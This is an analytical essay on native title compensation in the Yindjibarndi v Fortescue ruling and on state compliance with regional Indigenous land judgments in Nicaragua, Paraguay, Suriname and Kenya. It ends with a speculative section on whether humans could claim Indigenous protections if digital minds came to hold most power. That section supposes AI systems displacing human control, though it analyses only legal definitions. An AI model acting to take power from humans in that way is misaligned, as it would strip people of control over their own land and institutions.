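The Yindjibarndi claimed native title over part of the Pilbara in 2003. A court recognised it in 2017, including a right to exclusive possession of some of the land. In the meantime, the state granted mining leases and licences there to companies in the Fortescue group. The Yindjibarndi opposed the first leases before the Tribunal, but it allowed them, and the Yindjibarndi lost their appeals. Fortescue began mining at its Solomon Hub in October 2012 without a land-use agreement with them.

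Justice Stephen Burley's judgment in *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)* (2026) describes four huge open pits, a railway and a tailings dam. Fortescue has closed off about 135 square kilometres, which the Yindjibarndi may not enter without permission. Its own records list 240 heritage places from which it removed artefacts, and mining has completely destroyed 124 of those places. Government officials approved all of this without the approval of the Yindjibarndi's corporation. Middleton Cheedy, a Yindjibarndi witness, told the court that "the Mine is like a death for me". Fortescue expects to mine until about 2045, and restoring the land could take until the end of the century.

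Fortescue accepted that it owed the Yindjibarndi some compensation. A spokesperson told SBS that the company pays compensation under all seven of its other native title agreements. *Australian Indigenous group appeals compensation ruling over Fortescue's mining impact* (Burton, 2026) reports the company's earlier statement that it had sought a settlement for 15 years.

The two sides were far apart on the amount. The Yindjibarndi sought more than A$800 million for economic loss and A$1 billion for cultural loss. Fortescue put the economic loss at no more than A$95,197 and the cultural loss at no more than about A$8 million. The state put the economic loss at A$128,114 and the cultural loss at between A$5 million and A$10 million.

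### From Griffiths to A$136,757

Burley took his method from Northern Territory v Griffiths, which the High Court decided in 2019. The territory's government had granted land and built public works in the town of Timber Creek, extinguishing the native title of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples over 1.27 square kilometres. The court assessed their economic and cultural losses separately.

Nobody can sell native title on a market, so the High Court based the economic loss on the land's freehold value, the price of full ownership. That value was A$640,500, and the judges awarded half, A$320,250, because the peoples' rights were not exclusive. They added A$910,100 in simple interest and A$1.3 million for cultural loss, for a total of A$2,530,350.

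A valuer put the freehold value of the 563 square kilometres under Fortescue's Solomon leases and licences at only A$800,873, or about A$14 a hectare. According to Mondaq, Justice Burley valued exclusive native title at the full freehold value and non-exclusive title at half. He then reduced these amounts to reflect how long and how severely each lease or licence limited the Yindjibarndi's rights, since their title survives and regains its full effect when the leases end. Where licences overlapped, he counted the land only once.

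On 1 July 2026 the court awarded A$136,757 for economic loss, about a sixth of the freehold estimate. It added A$217,152 in compound interest because the Yindjibarndi would probably have invested the money or kept it in reserve.

### Why the judge rejected the price of consent

The Yindjibarndi had argued for a different measure of economic loss, based on the agreements that miners make with native title holders. In Griffiths, the High Court had described the economic value of native title as the sum its holders could fairly have demanded for their assent. That sum was hypothetical at Timber Creek, but the Yindjibarndi said that Pilbara miners regularly pay for such assent, typically with a royalty of about half a per cent.

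Burley assumed for the sake of argument that this market existed, but still rejected the claim. He read Griffiths as equating the economic value of native title with freehold value, which a trial judge could not exceed. He also relied on the state's ownership of the ore. Western Australia has reserved minerals to the state since 1899, so neither a native title holder nor a later buyer of freehold land there owns the iron underneath.

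He found that a royalty would measure the miner's gain, and would rise and fall with the price of ore even if the damage to the Yindjibarndi's rights stayed the same. It would also pay them far more for a temporary loss of rights than they could get if the state took their title. He put the difference at more than 100,000 times, but the published sums suggest about a thousand. He added that royalty claims would need expensive expert evidence, and that the evidence in this case did not prove the figure.

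The Native Title Act also required Burley to apply the compensation rules in Western Australia's Mining Act, which rule out payment for letting a miner onto land, for the value of minerals, or by reference to royalties. Western Australia, which collects royalties on the ore, had written the rule that denied the Yindjibarndi a share. In Saramaka, by contrast, the Inter-American Court had required a reasonable share of the benefits.

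The best argument for the judge's approach is equal treatment. Farmers do not own the iron ore under their land, and it would be odd if native title gave its holders more than full ownership would. But the Yindjibarndi were asking for the price of their agreement, not of the ore, and some farmers can charge for their agreement. Under the Mining Act, a miner generally needs the written consent of the owner and occupier to work the surface of private land that is under cultivation. Native title land does not count as private land under the Act. The rule therefore gives a power to refuse to cultivators but not to people who hunt, gather and hold ceremonies on their land, a distinction that resembles Locke's view of property.

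Burley's objection to measuring the buyer's gain is also hard to reconcile with his own account of Griffiths. He observed that the freehold method values what a purchaser would gain from the land, not what the holders lose, which is why native title in a city would cost more to extinguish than native title in the desert. If a buyer's interest in the land counts, the court needs a reason to imagine a buyer who wants pasture when the actual buyer wanted a mine. State ownership of the ore explains why the buyer would not pay for the ore, but not why he would pay nothing for permission to reach it.

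### The award for cultural loss

Under Griffiths, cultural loss covers the harm to a people's connection with its land. The court must choose a sum that society would rightly regard as appropriate, and the freehold limit does not apply. Burley assessed the harm to Yindjibarndi country as one connected landscape rather than valuing each cave or burial site separately. According to Mondaq, he found that the mines had permanently altered the Yindjibarndi's spiritual relationship with the land, so reopening it after mining would not undo the loss. He awarded A$150 million, the largest award for cultural loss by an Australian court.

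He tested this against Griffiths, where A$1.3 million for 1.27 square kilometres works out to about A$1 million per square kilometre. That rate would have justified about A$576 million for the land under Fortescue's leases and licences, which he rejected as excessive. He awarded about a quarter as much per square kilometre as in Griffiths. Some reduction is easy to defend because most of this land lies outside the mine and the Yindjibarndi keep their title, whereas the peoples at Timber Creek had lost theirs. But the Yindjibarndi had stronger rights over much of the land. If courts generally award less per square kilometre for larger areas, large projects will get a discount.

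### What a productive taker can afford

Suppose a piece of land would fetch A$1 million on the market, but its holders would not give it up for less than A$50 million. A mine there would be worth A$40 million. If the miner needs the holders' consent, there will be no deal, and there should not be one, because the mine is worth less than what it would destroy. If the miner only has to pay market value, it will pay A$1 million and build the mine.

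If better machinery made the same mine worth A$1 billion, holders who can refuse could bargain for anything between A$50 million and A$1 billion, but holders entitled to market value would still get A$1 million. A more productive taker can therefore make the holders richer under a property rule. Under a liability rule based on market value, it has more reason to take the land but pays the same price, which a sufficiently productive taker can nearly always afford.

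An award for cultural loss could correct much of this. If a court in the example added A$49 million for the holders' attachment to the land, the A$40 million mine would no longer be worth building, and the holders would receive what they consider the land worth if the A$1 billion mine went ahead. The addition can be large. In Yindjibarndi, the award for cultural loss was more than a thousand times the economic loss. Companies planning a marginal mine on land of great cultural importance now have to take the risk of such an award seriously.

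But cultural compensation still depends on the holders' loss, so it does not increase when the land becomes more valuable to the taker. The Solomon mines, including pits outside the claim area, can produce 75 million tonnes of ore a year and should run for more than thirty years. At an illustrative A$100 a tonne, the A$150 million award equals about one week's revenue. The award also reflects what a judge thinks Australian society would consider fair, and the Yindjibarndi never agreed to give up their country for that amount. A right to refuse would let people who would not sell at any price prevent the mining, and no award can do that.

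A right to refuse also has drawbacks, because its holders can block a mine that would benefit far more people than it harms. But the difficulty of getting consent from a thousand separate owners is much smaller here, since one corporation holds the title in trust for the Yindjibarndi. The mining company had one main party to persuade, though the community was divided over whether to make a deal.

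### Three appeals

All the main parties have appealed the ruling to the Full Court of the Federal Court, where several judges will review it. The Yindjibarndi voted unanimously in July to challenge the amount, according to Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026). The state's attorney-general said he supported compensation but was appealing to get clearer law for future settlements. McNamara (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling*, that Fortescue had also appealed, having already paid the award. The Full Court had not yet heard the appeals then.

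The Yindjibarndi again want the court to base economic loss on typical Pilbara royalties. They can point out that the parties in Griffiths had agreed to start from freehold value for nearly all the land, so the High Court did not have to choose between that and a royalty. But they must also overcome the Mining Act's ban and the finding that their evidence did not prove the amount.

The Yindjibarndi also want compensation for the split in their community, which they blame on Fortescue. A breakaway group, the Wirlu-Murra, had disagreed with the Yindjibarndi's corporation over whether to make a deal with the company. Burley held that the negotiations were not part of the act that gave rise to compensation, the grant of the leases, and that the evidence did not show that Fortescue had caused the split. If the first holding stands, a company that divides a people while seeking its consent will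 not have to pay for that harm under the Native Title Act.

### A desert water licence

Native title holders won a different kind of High Court case, over groundwater, on 5 August 2026. The Northern Territory had given Fortune Agribusiness a free licence to pump 40 gigalitres of groundwater a year for 30 years at Singleton Station, a cattle property north of Alice Springs, to grow fruit and vegetables. The Mpwerempwer Aboriginal Corporation said the pumping threatened the aquifer, community water supplies and at least 40 sacred sites that depend on groundwater. It had lost in two territory courts.

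The High Court quashed the licence on two grounds, according to NITV's *These Traditional Owners just had a big win for water and culture* (2026). The minister had not addressed whether special circumstances justified such a long licence, and the government had not given the corporation notice of the proposed conditions or a chance to comment on them. Neither ground gives native title holders a right to refuse or sets a price for the water. The application has gone back to the territory's decision-makers, who could grant the licence again if they follow the law.

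## What governments did after losing

Regional human rights tribunals depend on the losing government to carry out their orders. They cannot seize its property or send surveyors to mark a boundary. A company that defies an Australian judgment, by contrast, risks losing its assets. Fortescue paid the Yindjibarndi award while still appealing against it.

In the six leading regional human rights cases, Awas Tingni received title, the Sawhoyamaxa recovered their land and the Yakye Axa accepted substitute land, all years late. The Saramaka, the Endorois and the Ogiek still have no collective title.

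| Case | Order on land | Deadline | What the state did | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awas Tingni v. Nicaragua (2001) | Mark out and title the territory | 15 months | Passed a titling law in early 2003; titled 73,394 hectares in December 2008 | Dealing with settlers on the land |
| Yakye Axa v. Paraguay (2005) | Return the land or provide an agreed substitute | Three years | Bought about 12,300 hectares of substitute land in 2012 | Road access and services, both long delayed |
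| Sawhoyamaxa v. Paraguay (2006) | Return the land or provide an agreed substitute | Three years | Expropriated 14,404 hectares in June 2014 | Much of the development programme |
| Saramaka v. Suriname (2007) | Mark out and title the territory; review concessions | Three years for title | Paid compensation | Boundaries, title and a law on collective rights |
| Endorois v. Kenya (2009) | Return the land; allow unrestricted access | None for land; a report within three months | Registered the community's council; set up a task force in 2014 | Land, secure access and compensation |
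| Ogiek v. Kenya (2017 and 2022) | Mark out and title ancestral land | June 2024 for title | Set up task forces; drafted rules for a compensation fund in 2026 | Title, payment and publication of the judgments |

### A title without control of the land

Nicaragua came closest to complying. In early 2003 it passed Law 445, which set up a procedure for titling Indigenous and Afro-descendant land on the Caribbean coast. Awas Tingni, a community of the Indigenous Mayangna people, waited almost six more years for its title, partly because neighbouring Miskitu communities claimed some of the same territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found in *Case of the Mayagna (Sumo) Awas Tingni Community v. Nicaragua* (2008) that by May 2008 the state had created the titling procedure and complied with the monetary orders, but had not titled the land. The two sides then agreed a timetable for titling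 it by August. The government handed over the title on 14 December, which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR, 2008) called "a critical step forward" in a press release.

The Inter-American Court closed the case four months later, declaring in *Case of the Mayagna (Sumo) Awas Tingni Community v. Nicaragua* (2009) that the state had complied fully. But Law 445 has a further stage, title clearing, in which the authorities deal with outsiders who occupy or claim titled land. The community's representatives had told the Court they feared that officials would use this stage to grant outsiders rights in the territory, while the Commission had hoped title clearing would happen soon. The 2001 judgment had ordered the state only to mark out and title the land, so the Court was entitled to close the case under the judgment's terms.

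Settlers have since moved onto parts of the territory, as they have across Nicaragua's northern Caribbean region, and cleared forest for crops and cattle. The government could let this happen by leaving the settlers there, without having to persuade a court that they would use the land better than the Mayangna. Once the Court had closed its file, the community could no longer complain through a monitoring procedure.

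### Paraguay and Suriname

The owner of Loma Verde kept the ranch that the Yakye Axa had claimed. In 2012 Paraguay bought about 12,300 hectares elsewhere for the community, which had agreed to accept the land, but it had no usable road. The road had to cross other people's ranches and took years to build. Meanwhile, many families stayed beside the highway where they had camped since 1996.

In March 2013 the Sawhoyamaxa stopped waiting and went back onto the ranch they had claimed. In June 2014, 23 years after the community filed its claim, Paraguay's Congress passed a law expropriating the ranch for them. The companies that held the land asked the Supreme Court to strike down the law and lost.

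An expropriation law or a purchase does not complete the return of land. Chavez reports in *Cases of the Indigenous Communities Yakye Axa, Sawhoyamxa, Xákmok Kásek v. Paraguay* that a June 2015 order found Paraguay had not, at the date of the hearing, met its duty to return land or provide a suitable alternative to any of the three communities. Paraguay had also withdrawn money from a fund for buying the land.

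Suriname paid compensation to the Saramaka but did not mark out or title their territory, and kept licensing logging and mining there. Any such licence issued without their FPIC breaches the Court's interim rule. A bill on the collective rights of Indigenous and tribal peoples reached parliament in 2021 and then stalled. A general law would also cover the other Maroon and Indigenous peoples, who together claim much of the country's forested interior, so the government has more at stake than the Saramaka territory.

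### Kenya, twice

Fourteen years after the African Commission ruled for the Endorois, Kenya had fully carried out one of the Commission's seven recommendations, registering the Endorois Welfare Council, according to ESCR-Net's *Push for Implementation of Endorois Decision* (2024). WITNESS's *The Impact of Non-implementation of the African Commission's Endorois Decision* (2022) also lists the registration as fully implemented, but lists land restitution and compensation as partly implemented. Both accounts come from the Endorois' supporters. ESCR-Net's harsher account is easier to defend because it reports the money that did arrive and still finds that Kenya returned no land.

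The community received modest sums. It was paid royalties once, from the sale of genetic material. Its council also got the community's share of the reserve's revenue raised from 10 to 25 per cent, though the county government then kept part of the money for infrastructure at the lake. An Endorois warden now runs the reserve, but ESCR-Net says outsiders get most of the jobs there, despite the old promise to the community.

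Kenya appointed a task force on the Endorois decision in September 2014. Its members visited the community once, without proper notice, and their one-year term ended without a report. According to Minority Rights Group International, a deputy director of Kenya's national human rights commission attributed this to a lack of political will and inadequate funding for the task force.

The delay may also be harming Lake Bogoria. ESCR-Net reports that herders without pasture have taken up farming and in some cases charcoal burning, and that eroded soil is silting up the lake. The letter gives no measurements. If it is right, the eviction has damaged the place Kenya said it was protecting.

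The Ogiek have received even less money than the Endorois, although the Ogiek have binding judgments and the Endorois have only recommendations. Kenya did not publish the judgments in its official gazette, which would have cost very little. It was supposed to report on its progress by June 2023, but three lawyers for the state appeared without the report at the African Court's first compliance hearing in November 2024, according to Rights and Resources Initiative's *Justice delayed is justice denied*. The Court gave them another ninety days.

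At the resumed hearing in June 2025, the government blamed the delay on a shortage of money and political reshuffles, according to The Standard's *Government cites financial constraints, political reshuffles in Ogiek case delay*. It also argued that states can take eight to eleven years to comply with regional judgments. Claridge (2026), in *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority*, writes that the government reportedly put 890 million shillings towards renovating State House that same year, more than five times what it owed the Ogiek. Claridge was the Ogiek's lead counsel for much of the case, but her comparison still weakens the government's claim that it was short of money.

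Evictions continued after the Ogiek won their case against Kenya at the African Court. ESCR-Net counts about 600 people evicted in 2020 and 700 in 2023. In the 2023 operation, armed forest and wildlife guards burned houses and schools, according to Claridge. The African Court held in 2022 that access to the forest was not enough, but in March 2024 Kenya's National Land Commission proposed resettling some Ogiek and considering permits for others to keep bees, gather medicine and worship there.

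On 4 December 2025 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled for the first time on whether a state had obeyed it. It found that Kenya had taken some steps, including legislation and consultative forums, but had not paid the compensation, titled the land, set up the community fund or published the court's judgments. The court rejected political transition as a reason for not publishing them.

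The Court was much more cautious about what should happen next. It declined to issue an emergency order against further evictions, reasoning that full compliance would deal with the harm. This reasoning is unconvincing, because people were losing their homes while Kenya had failed to comply for years. The Court also chose not to report Kenya to the African Union's heads of state, which the Ogiek's side had argued it could do. It gave Kenya until June 2026 to file a detailed plan and a progress report, and Claridge wrote that the report was still pending.

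In November 2026 Kenya's treasury published draft rules for the fund to hold the Ogiek's compensation. The Standard's *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* stresses that the rules do not themselves pay anyone. Radio Generation's *Treasury seeks public views on Sh157.85m Ogiek community fund* reports that the treasury is taking comments until 15 December and has scheduled public meetings in Nakuru and Narok, with an interpreter for Ogiek speakers. The government has not set a comparable timetable for the land.

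### How often states comply

Six cases are too few to give a compliance rate. *The Effectiveness of the Inter-American System of Human Rights Protection* (Fernando Basch and colleagues, 2010) tracked 462 remedies from decisions and settlements in that system between 2001 and 2006. It found full compliance with 36 per cent of them, partial compliance with 14 per cent and no compliance with the other half. States paid money and made symbolic amends far more often than they prosecuted offenders or changed laws.

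Frans Viljoen and Lirette Louw (2007) studied 44 African Commission decisions from 1994 to 2004. They found that governments had complied fully with 14 per cent, partly with 32 per cent and not at all with 30 per cent. In the rest, events such as a change of government had resolved the matter or the outcome was unclear. According to the African Court's own reports from the early 2020s, governments had fully complied with fewer than a tenth of its judgments.

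Basch counted individual remedies, while Viljoen and Louw counted whole cases, so these figures don't show that the Inter-American system works better. A state that carries out four orders out of five scores 80 per cent on the first method but only "partial" on the second. Neither sample consists of land cases, which often require the kind of legal change that states avoid.

Ecuador followed the general pattern after losing the Sarayaku case. It paid the roughly $1.4 million the Court awarded, and its ministers apologised in the village in October 2014. Ten years after the judgment, most of the explosives were still in the forest and Ecuador had no law on prior consultation. Nicaragua is a partial exception because it changed its law before it titled the land, while Kenya has not even paid the Ogiek.

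Alexandra Huneeus offered one explanation in *Courts Resisting Courts* (2011). She found that states carried out Inter-American Court orders most often when the executive could act alone, and less often when legislators, prosecutors or judges were also needed. A finance ministry can pay an award by itself, but returning land may take a survey, a statute, compensation for the current owner and the cooperation of a forestry agency that opposes the transfer.

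Paying the award also lets the government keep what it wanted. Suriname owed the Saramaka little compared with the value of their timber and gold. A state that pays such an award and keeps control of the land is in practice applying a liability rule, under which it can take the land if it pays compensation. The award is also far too low as a price for the land, because the tribunal set it to compensate for past harm and assumed the land would be returned.

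### What moves a government

Monitoring hearings help a little. They force officials to produce a document and set a date, though officials can still miss that date. Awas Tingni got its title after more than six years of delay, in the same year that the parties agreed a timetable under the Court's supervision. Kenya finally filed its Ogiek report three weeks before the rescheduled hearing. Claridge cites a 2024 study by Aníbal Pérez-Liñán and Angie Atehortúa, which found that the Inter-American Court's oversight raised compliance by about 3 per cent a year, and that this effect depended on civil society taking part.

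Domestic courts have more power over officials, and in Kenya they have used it for and against the Ogiek and Endorois. After the 2023 evictions, the Ogiek asked the Environment and Land Court in Nakuru for protection. In May 2024 the court dismissed their claim to the land because the Mau is a public forest under Kenyan law, although the African Court had already recognised it as Ogiek ancestral land.

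That September the Nakuru court ordered the government to settle the residents of six schemes on 35,301 hectares of the Eastern Mau, finding that they had lived there legally since 1995. The lands ministry approved a budget of about 16 million shillings and sent 28 officers, who put up 75 boundary pillars in four weeks, according to The Standard's *Ministry of Lands reveals why settlement of Eastern Mau residents stalled*. The government is evidently able to survey the Mau when a Kenyan court orders it to. Claridge links the survey to the May ruling, but the ministry's status report links it to the September one. A UN special rapporteur called for a halt to the demarcation because it violated Ogiek rights.

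Private owners slow restitution because the state has to buy them out or defeat them in court. But they can't be the main obstacle, since the Sawhoyamaxa recovered land from private companies while Kenya and Suriname have failed to title land the state controls. The size of the claim may matter more. Paraguay had to return one ranch, whereas the Ogiek's land lies in a far larger forest that is also a major water catchment. Governments also see new income in standing forests. *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting to stay*, published in The Standard, describes how carbon markets have raised the value of forests like the Mau, and how Indigenous communities fear offset projects will shut them out.

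Lenders and donors can make non-compliance expensive. When Nicaragua passed Law 445, the World Bank was pressing for an Indigenous land law as part of a land administration loan, so the Court's ruling was not the only pressure behind the law. In Kenya, the European Union suspended money for a forest and water programme in January 2018 after forest guards reportedly shot dead a member of the Sengwer, another forest people. The suspension did not stop the later Ogiek evictions.

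A change of government can help or hinder compliance. Daniel Ortega returned to power in Nicaragua in 2007, allied with an Indigenous party from the Caribbean coast, and Awas Tingni received its land title the next year. His government later did little about the settlers. Viljoen and Louw found that political conditions predicted compliance with the African Commission better than legal ones did.

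Organised communities keep pressing their case between elections. Lawyers from the University of Arizona and their partners continued to help Awas Tingni after the judgment until it had its title. The Sawhoyamaxa put pressure on Congress by occupying the ranch, at the risk of another eviction. The ten Ogiek communities have agreed their boundaries, begun mapping them, compiled registers of members and written bylaws for protecting the forest. The Kenyan government can no longer say that it doesn't know whom to give the land to, but the Ogiek cannot issue the title themselves.

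None of this is backed by force. The African Union and the Organization of American States, to which the two regional courts report, rely mainly on diplomatic pressure. Many of their member governments have land disputes of their own and little wish to set a precedent.

### Whether an unenforced judgment is empty

The Ogiek won in 2017, won again in 2022 and obtained a finding of non-compliance in 2025, but Kenya gave them neither title nor money during that time. Norway kept the Fosen turbines running after its own supreme court had ruled against them, so the problem isn't confined to poor states or international tribunals. Litigation also takes money and leaders' time that a community might have used to negotiate or to register land under national law. Studies of compliance may also overstate the tribunals' influence, since a state can count as complying when it does something it would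 have done anyway.

But compliance rates leave out the effects on people who were not parties to the case. Under Law 445, Nicaragua titled more than twenty Indigenous and Afro-descendant territories, covering nearly a third of the country. Most of those peoples had never had a case before the Inter-American Court. Many now face settlers too, but a people with a registered title can at least prove that the settlers are trespassing. Judgments also influence other tribunals. Suriname has not titled Saramaka land, yet the African Commission applied the Saramaka safeguards in the Endorois case, and in the Ogiek case the African Court drew on Inter-American awards.

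The evidence on bargaining power is weaker. The Endorois council obtained its larger share of reserve revenue after the Commission told Kenya to pay royalties. The decision probably helped, though the county might have agreed to some increase anyway.

The Endorois Welfare Council has also won a case it brought in a Kenyan court. In February 2026 the Environment and Land Court annulled a 2016 notice that had turned about 13,195 hectares at Arabal into public forest, and permanently barred the government from evicting the Endorois there. The Standard's *Over 18,000 survive eviction as court declares forest gazettement illegal* reports that the judge, Millicent Odeny, relied on Kenya's constitution and on the government's failure to consult properly. She also held that any later decision about the land requires the community's participation. Registering the council was the one recommendation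 from the earlier decision that Kenya fully carried out. It required almost nothing of the government and may have turned out to be one of the more valuable parts of that decision, although the Arabal ruling does not give back the shore of Lake Bogoria.

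## Whether humanity could count as an Indigenous people

Kenya told the African Commission that the Endorois were not a distinct people, and Suriname told the Inter-American Court that the Saramaka did not qualify for protection. Each tribunal had to decide whether the group qualified before it could rule on the land. Humans would face the same question if digital minds held most of the world's power and humans invoked these rules to keep their land. Humans lived on Earth first, but earlier presence is only one factor in most definitions of Indigenous peoples, and some definitions also depend on who holds power.

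### What the definitions ask for

José Martínez Cobo, a UN special rapporteur, wrote the most widely cited definition of Indigenous peoples in the 1980s. Daes (1996) quotes it in *The concept of "indigenous people"*. Under this definition, Indigenous peoples must have historical continuity with the societies that lived on their territory before invasion and colonisation, consider themselves distinct from the societies that now prevail there, and be determined to pass on their ancestral land and identity. They must also "form at present non-dominant sectors of society".

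Article 1 of ILO Convention 169 defines Indigenous peoples without reference to power. They are peoples who descend from those who lived in a country when it was conquered or colonised, or when its present borders were drawn, and who have kept some of their own institutions. The Convention gives the same rights to tribal peoples, whom it defines by their distinct society and customs, much as the Inter-American Court defined the Saramaka.

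Erica-Irene Daes chaired the UN's Working Group on Indigenous Populations, where Indigenous representatives met governments every year. In a 1996 paper, she listed four factors that lawyers and international bodies had considered relevant to whether a people is Indigenous. She warned that these factors cannot form a definition, because each may be present to a greater or lesser degree.

In Africa, where most people descend from precolonial inhabitants, the *Report of the African Commission's Working Group of Experts on Indigenous Populations/Communities* (African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, 2005) gave little weight to who came first and emphasised attachment to traditional land and marginalisation by the dominant society. The Maasai count as Indigenous although, according to their own oral histories, they reached Tanzania only several hundred years ago (History News Network).

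UNDRIP does not define Indigenous peoples. *Indigenous Peoples* (2016) describes the UN's approach as constructivist, meaning that requirements emerge gradually from practice. Many Indigenous representatives wanted no definition, and the Asia Pacific Forum quotes Daes's remark that their peoples "have suffered from definitions imposed on them by others". But some representatives from Asia asked for a formal definition because they feared that without one, governments would deny that their countries had any Indigenous peoples.

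Benedict Kingsbury, a New Zealand international lawyer, argued for flexible criteria in *"Indigenous Peoples" in International Law* (1998). Several Asian governments said that the concept applied only to lands that Europeans had settled. Kingsbury thought that a rigid definition would either exclude vulnerable groups in Asia or depart from how people used the term. He proposed a few essential requirements and a set of indicators whose weight depends on context.

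| Source | Earlier presence | Distinct culture | Self-identification | Subjugation | Non-dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Cobo | Continuity with pre-colonial societies | Yes | Yes | Implied by invasion | Yes, at present |
| ILO 169, Indigenous | Descent from earlier inhabitants | Own institutions | Fundamental | No | No |
| ILO 169, tribal | No | Yes | Fundamental | No | No |
| Daes | Priority in time | Yes, by choice | Yes, with recognition by others | Yes, past or present | Not listed |
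| African Commission's working group | Attachment to land instead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| Kingsbury | Long connection with the region | Wish to stay distinct | Yes | Suffered, or vulnerable to it | Ordinarily |

### First occupancy and prior occupancy

Claiming to have been first on the land is different from claiming to have been there before someone else. Waldron (2003), in *Indigeneity? First Peoples and Last Occupancy*, argues that advocates of Indigenous rights conflate the two claims, although they rest on different principles.

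The principle of first occupancy gives title to whoever took possession of empty land, because that person dispossessed nobody. Prior occupancy protects whatever arrangements existed when newcomers arrived, however those arrangements arose, because people have an interest in stability and peace. In the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, a Māori group called Ngāti Mutunga invaded in 1835 and killed or enslaved the Moriori who lived there. Britain annexed the islands in 1842. First occupancy favours the Moriori. Prior occupancy would have required Britain to leave Ngāti Mutunga's holdings alone, though Waldron adds that slavery calls for redress however long it has lasted.

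He thinks neither principle supports large-scale restitution today. Under prior occupancy, the colonial taking was wrong, but a century or two later the same principle also protects the settlers' descendants, who by then have stable arrangements. First occupancy avoids this problem, but it requires a history free of conquest, which few peoples can show. It is also subject to Locke's proviso, so arriving first does not entitle a people with far more than it needs to shut out newcomers who have nowhere else to go.

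This is a strong argument against relying on dates, but much of the law doesn't depend on them. The Inter-American Court protected the Sawhoyamaxa because of their continuing relationship with their land. It also protected the Saramaka, although they were not the first occupants of theirs. Waldron set aside a people's interest in keeping its culture in its original habitat, and accepted that this interest might distinguish Indigenous claims from those of immigrants.

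### Brazil's date

A long legal fight in Brazil shows how much a land claim can depend on the date a court uses to test occupation. The 1988 constitution recognises Indigenous peoples' original rights to the lands they traditionally occupy, and sets no cut-off date. In 2009, in a case about the Raposa Serra do Sol territory, the Supreme Court used 5 October 1988, the day the constitution came into force. Under the rule that developed from this decision, a people could claim land only if it was there that day or was resisting its expulsion, in court or on the ground. In 2014 a panel of the court used the date to annul the recognition of Guyraroká, a territory from which ranchers had driven the Guarani-Kaiowá decades earlier.

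The full court rejected the cut-off in September 2023, in a case about the Xokleng people of southern Brazil. Within days, Congress passed a bill to restore it, which became law in December when Congress overrode President Lula's veto. The court struck down that part of the law in December 2025. That same month, the Senate approved a constitutional amendment to restore the cut-off, which also needed the lower house's approval.

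Farmers want a cutoff date because without one they cannot be sure their titles are safe. But many of the expulsions happened before 1988, and until then Brazilian law had long treated Indigenous people as wards of the state, so few could have gone to court in time. The choice of date can therefore determine whether an expulsion supports a valid claim.

### Applying the criteria to humanity

None of these writers discussed digital minds. This section applies their criteria to humanity by analogy, and the conclusions are not theirs.

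Humans would easily pass a crude test of having been present before digital minds, but unlike any colonised people, they would have made the newcomers. Some government delegations told the UN that only peoples subjugated by settlers from overseas should count as Indigenous. This rule would exclude humanity, since digital minds would come from human data centres. Daes rejected it because nobody could say how far an aggressor must travel for the rule to apply. On her reasoning, neighbours can also dispossess a people, and presumably so could newcomers whom the inhabitants had built.

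Humanity's role as the creator of digital minds does more to weaken a claim based on first occupancy. Most settlers in America had left a home elsewhere, but digital minds would have no other home, and the people invoking first occupancy against them would have created them. Humans would also have to treat the whole species as the first occupant to set aside thousands of years of conquest. Waldron rejects this argument for Māori as a whole, and it is no stronger for humanity.

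Prior occupancy suits humans better, at least for a while. It would require digital minds to respect existing human institutions regardless of how humans had acquired the land. But it would later, perhaps soon, also protect arrangements the digital minds had established. Shulman and Bostrom point out that minds on fast hardware could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. If connection with a place is measured in subjective years, recent arrivals could soon claim a longer connection than any human family. Counting in calendar years would avoid this, but a court would need a reason to prefer them.

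A cut-off date would matter as much as it does in Brazil. A date set before humans lost power would secure what they hold now, including land that some of them took from others, while a later date would exclude whatever they had lost in the meantime.

The requirement of being a distinct people is harder to meet. Humanity has thousands of cultures and no institution through which it could give or withhold FPIC. The UN General Assembly represents states, many of which have spent decades resisting the Indigenous peoples inside their borders. Culture also might not separate humans from digital minds, which might speak human languages and have learned from human books. Humans could start to identify as one people, but Daes lists recognition by others alongside self-identification. That recognition would have to come from the digital minds or from a state that they influenced. A people can do little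 when the authorities withhold recognition, as Kenya did from the Ogiek while recognising the Maasai.

The biggest obstacle is that humans are now dominant and so do not meet Martínez Cobo's definition. They would begin to meet it only after losing control, and by then they would be asking for protection from those who had gained it. Daes's fourth factor covers a people that has suffered dispossession, even if the suffering has stopped, but not one that merely expects to suffer. She also argued that a people would remain Indigenous if the realisation of its rights ended its non-dominance, but on these definitions humanity could not gain that status before losing power.

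Kingsbury's criteria come closest to allowing an early claim, because a group can qualify by being vulnerable to severe disruption, even if it has not yet suffered any. A species that might soon face more productive competitors could plausibly count as vulnerable. But Kingsbury ordinarily required a group to be non-dominant, and he wrote about ethnic groups, not a species.

The tribal category in Convention 169 does not depend on how much power a people has or whether it was there first. A human community that lived by its own customs inside a mostly digital society, much as the Saramaka did inside Suriname, might qualify. Humans who lived under the same general laws as everyone else probably would not. The Convention would therefore protect particular communities but not most of humanity.

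Being outnumbered would not be enough either. Francesco Capotorti's definition of a minority, which Daes quotes, requires a group to be both smaller than the rest of the population and non-dominant. Humans could become a small fraction of all minds while still owning the land, the power stations and the computers. White South Africans were similarly outnumbered but dominant under apartheid.

### The Afrikaners in Geneva

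In the mid-1990s some Afrikaners asked the UN to treat them as an Indigenous people. Afrikaners descend mainly from Dutch settlers who began arriving at the Cape in the seventeenth century, and Afrikaner governments ran apartheid until the 1994 elections brought the African National Congress to power. The anthropologist Adam Kuper opened *The return of the native* and its magazine version, New Humanist's *Return of the native*, with a Boer delegation that demanded admission to a UN meeting in Geneva. The delegates said the new government threatened their traditional culture. According to Kuper, they were thrown out of the meeting.

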